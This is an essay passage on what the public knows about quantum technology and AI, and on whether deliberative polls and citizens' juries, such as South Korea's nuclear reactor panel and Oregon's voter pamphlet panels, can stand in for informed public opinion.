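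Explanations teach people some physics. In *Like a coin spinning in the air* (Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer, 2026), 1,167 people representative of the Dutch population read a news article about a new quantum computer. Some versions had an extra paragraph explaining a quantum phenomenon, either directly or with a metaphor, such as a spinning coin that is both heads and tails until it lands. Readers of either explanation understood the phenomenon better than people who had read neither, but felt that they understood the article less well. Perhaps they had noticed how much there was to understand, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did when they tried to explain how a zip works. The explanations had no direct effect on readers' attitudes to quantum technology.

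A rise in confidence is therefore poor evidence of learning. *Quantum at a Music Festival* (Koeman, Romp and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 812 people before and after they visited an exhibit at the Dutch festival Lowlands, typically for about 20 minutes. On a five-point scale, visitors' average confidence in their knowledge rose from 2.1 to 2.8, while their interest in learning more fell from 3.9 to 3.5. The study did not test whether they knew more. The visitors were also highly educated and had chosen to come in. Still, the study did compare their answers before and after the visit. In a review it cites, only 11 of 128 Swiss science communication projects (8.6%) compared people's knowledge and attitudes in this way.

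There are some signs that people can learn about the uses of quantum technology without knowing much physics. In *Making Sense of Quantum Technology*, Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people, including policymakers and journalists, who dealt with quantum technology but had no degree in it. Most discussed its social and economic effects in a balanced way, and some compared its abilities with those of AI. But their work gave them reasons to learn about it. The Quantum Insider's *Europeans Back Quantum Tech to Tackle Big Challenges, New Survey Shows* (2025) reports that in a 2025 survey of adults in France and Germany, 78% had heard of quantum technology but only 29% said they understood what it was. More than half were still excited about what it could do for healthcare, according to World Quantum Day.

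### What people know about AI

People have far more experience of AI, but their knowledge of it is uneven. In a survey of 3,513 British residents published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 61% had heard of large language models and 40% had used one. While 93% had heard of driverless cars, only 18% knew that AI could help assess whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits, and claimants can't challenge such a system if they don't know it exists.

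Many users also have the wrong idea of how a chatbot works. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and only 28% correctly answered that it predicts which words should come next. De Jong's approach would let people make this mistake because it is about design, but it could easily lead to a mistake about function. A person who thinks a chatbot is reading from a database has little reason to suspect that it has invented a court case. The public therefore probably needs to know a few facts about how AI works, the ones that help people predict what it will do.

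### Briefing a few people properly

Surveys record what people think when they have had little reason to study a subject. Julia Cramer, who worked on several of the quantum studies, told Quantum Delta NL that a society with no idea what it is getting into can't make informed choices. It is possible to teach a few hundred people about one technology, though not to teach a whole society about every technology.

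The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite people from it to a meeting. Participants receive a balanced briefing, discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. They then answer the survey again. A citizens' jury works similarly but has fewer members, often 12 to 30, who usually write recommendations together.

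South Korea used this kind of process to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. In 2017 the government stopped work on Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were about 30% complete, and promised to respect the result. The organisers surveyed 20,000 people, of whom about 6,000 were willing to take part, and selected 500 to match the population. After a month of study and a final weekend of discussion, the 471 who completed the process could answer about six of eight factual questions, up from about three at the start. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 59.5%, and support for abandoning them rose from 28% to 40.5%, because the undecided made up their minds. The government restarted construction.

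These people had learned a lot, but their views did not all move in the same direction. They also separated two questions that campaigners often treat as one, since a small majority wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. However, nuclear power was a familiar technology with decades of records to study.

Genome editing is a harder test, because nobody has long experience of its effects. Donrich Thaldar and colleagues took steps to make sure that a diverse group of 30 South Africans knew the basics, then held three evenings of online discussion with them. In results published in 2022, an overwhelming majority supported heritable editing to prevent genetic disease or to give children immunity to HIV and tuberculosis, provided that it was safe and effective. Most opposed using it for enhancement. The group came to base its judgements largely on how serious a condition was,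 which a yes-or-no poll would not show.

A British jury met for four days near Cambridge in the same year. Its 21 members all had personal or family experience of genetic conditions, so they knew things about living with disease that a random sample would not. Most concluded that the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. But the jury was not a representative sample of the British public, so its vote was not an estimate of national opinion.

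AI companies have begun to use deliberation too. In November 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, working with companies including Meta and Cohere, held an online forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. About 500 people from the United States and India took part. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks, but cautious about medical and financial ones, and more favourable if an agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They didn't need to understand neural networks to reach these sensible conclusions. But the conclusions concern how companies should design agents, and don't settle whether companies should build more powerful ones.

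### Small groups, leading questions and no power

Critics of these exercises point first to their size. If opinion in a country is evenly split, a random sample of 30 people will typically be within about 18 percentage points of the true figure, and one of 471 people within about 4.5. People who are willing to give up several days may also differ from those who refuse. A large, carefully selected panel partly overcomes these problems, but a jury of 30 can't. Such a jury can still discover reasons and compromises that an opinion poll would not.

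Organisers can influence the result through the question they ask. The British jurors had to say whether there were *any* circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law, so one convincing case was enough to justify a yes. The South Africans assumed that editing was safe and effective, which scientists do not yet know. A forum held with AI companies might avoid questions the companies do not want answered. In Korea, supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote part of the briefing material, which is a good safeguard. Organisers can also let participants call their own witnesses and change the question, or have a rival group run the same exercise to see whether the answer changes.

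Critics are often right that panels have no power. The British jury could only make a recommendation, and companies can ignore what a forum tells them. Korea is the best counterexample, because its government promised to follow the panel's decision before knowing what it would be. It could promise this partly because the choice was clear and one government controlled both reactors. No single government could make the same promise about superintelligence.

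A panel that spends a month studying one AI model may be out of date when the next appears, and the experts who brief the panel may not know everything the model can do. A standing panel that met again after each major release could keep up better, but its members would gradually become specialists and less like the people they were supposed to represent.

### Whether a panel can stand in for everyone

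The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that this problem affects even a panel that meets once. Its members resemble the public when they arrive, but if they learn a lot and change their minds, they stop resembling it. Other people then can't trust the verdict on the grounds that the panel thinks like them. Accepting it would mean deferring to a group they did not choose, without having heard the reasons that persuaded its members.

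Fishkin would reply that the panel represents what the public *would* think if everyone had the same chance to learn. That is a good reason to listen to the panel, but a much weaker reason to treat the rest of the public as having agreed. Similarly, a doctor can't operate on one patient just because a well-informed patient in the next bed would have consented.

A panel can more plausibly stand in for everyone when the question is whom to trust. Most people can't spend days finding out whether a company's scientists answer objections or avoid them, which is one of Anderson's tests of an expert. A panel can do this for them, and it has some advantages over another committee of experts. Its members began by knowing as little as everyone else, and most have no career or investment to protect. They can report which claims survived questioning and which risks the experts could not rule out, but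 they have no special authority on whether those risks are worth taking.

Oregon has used citizen panels to inform other voters instead of deciding for them. In 2010 a panel of 24 citizens spent several days studying a proposal for longer minimum prison sentences, and 21 of them opposed it. The state printed their reasons in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. When John Gastil and colleagues showed the panel's statement to voters in an experiment, support for the proposal fell sharply. But many Oregonians never read the statement, and the proposal passed with 57% of the vote.
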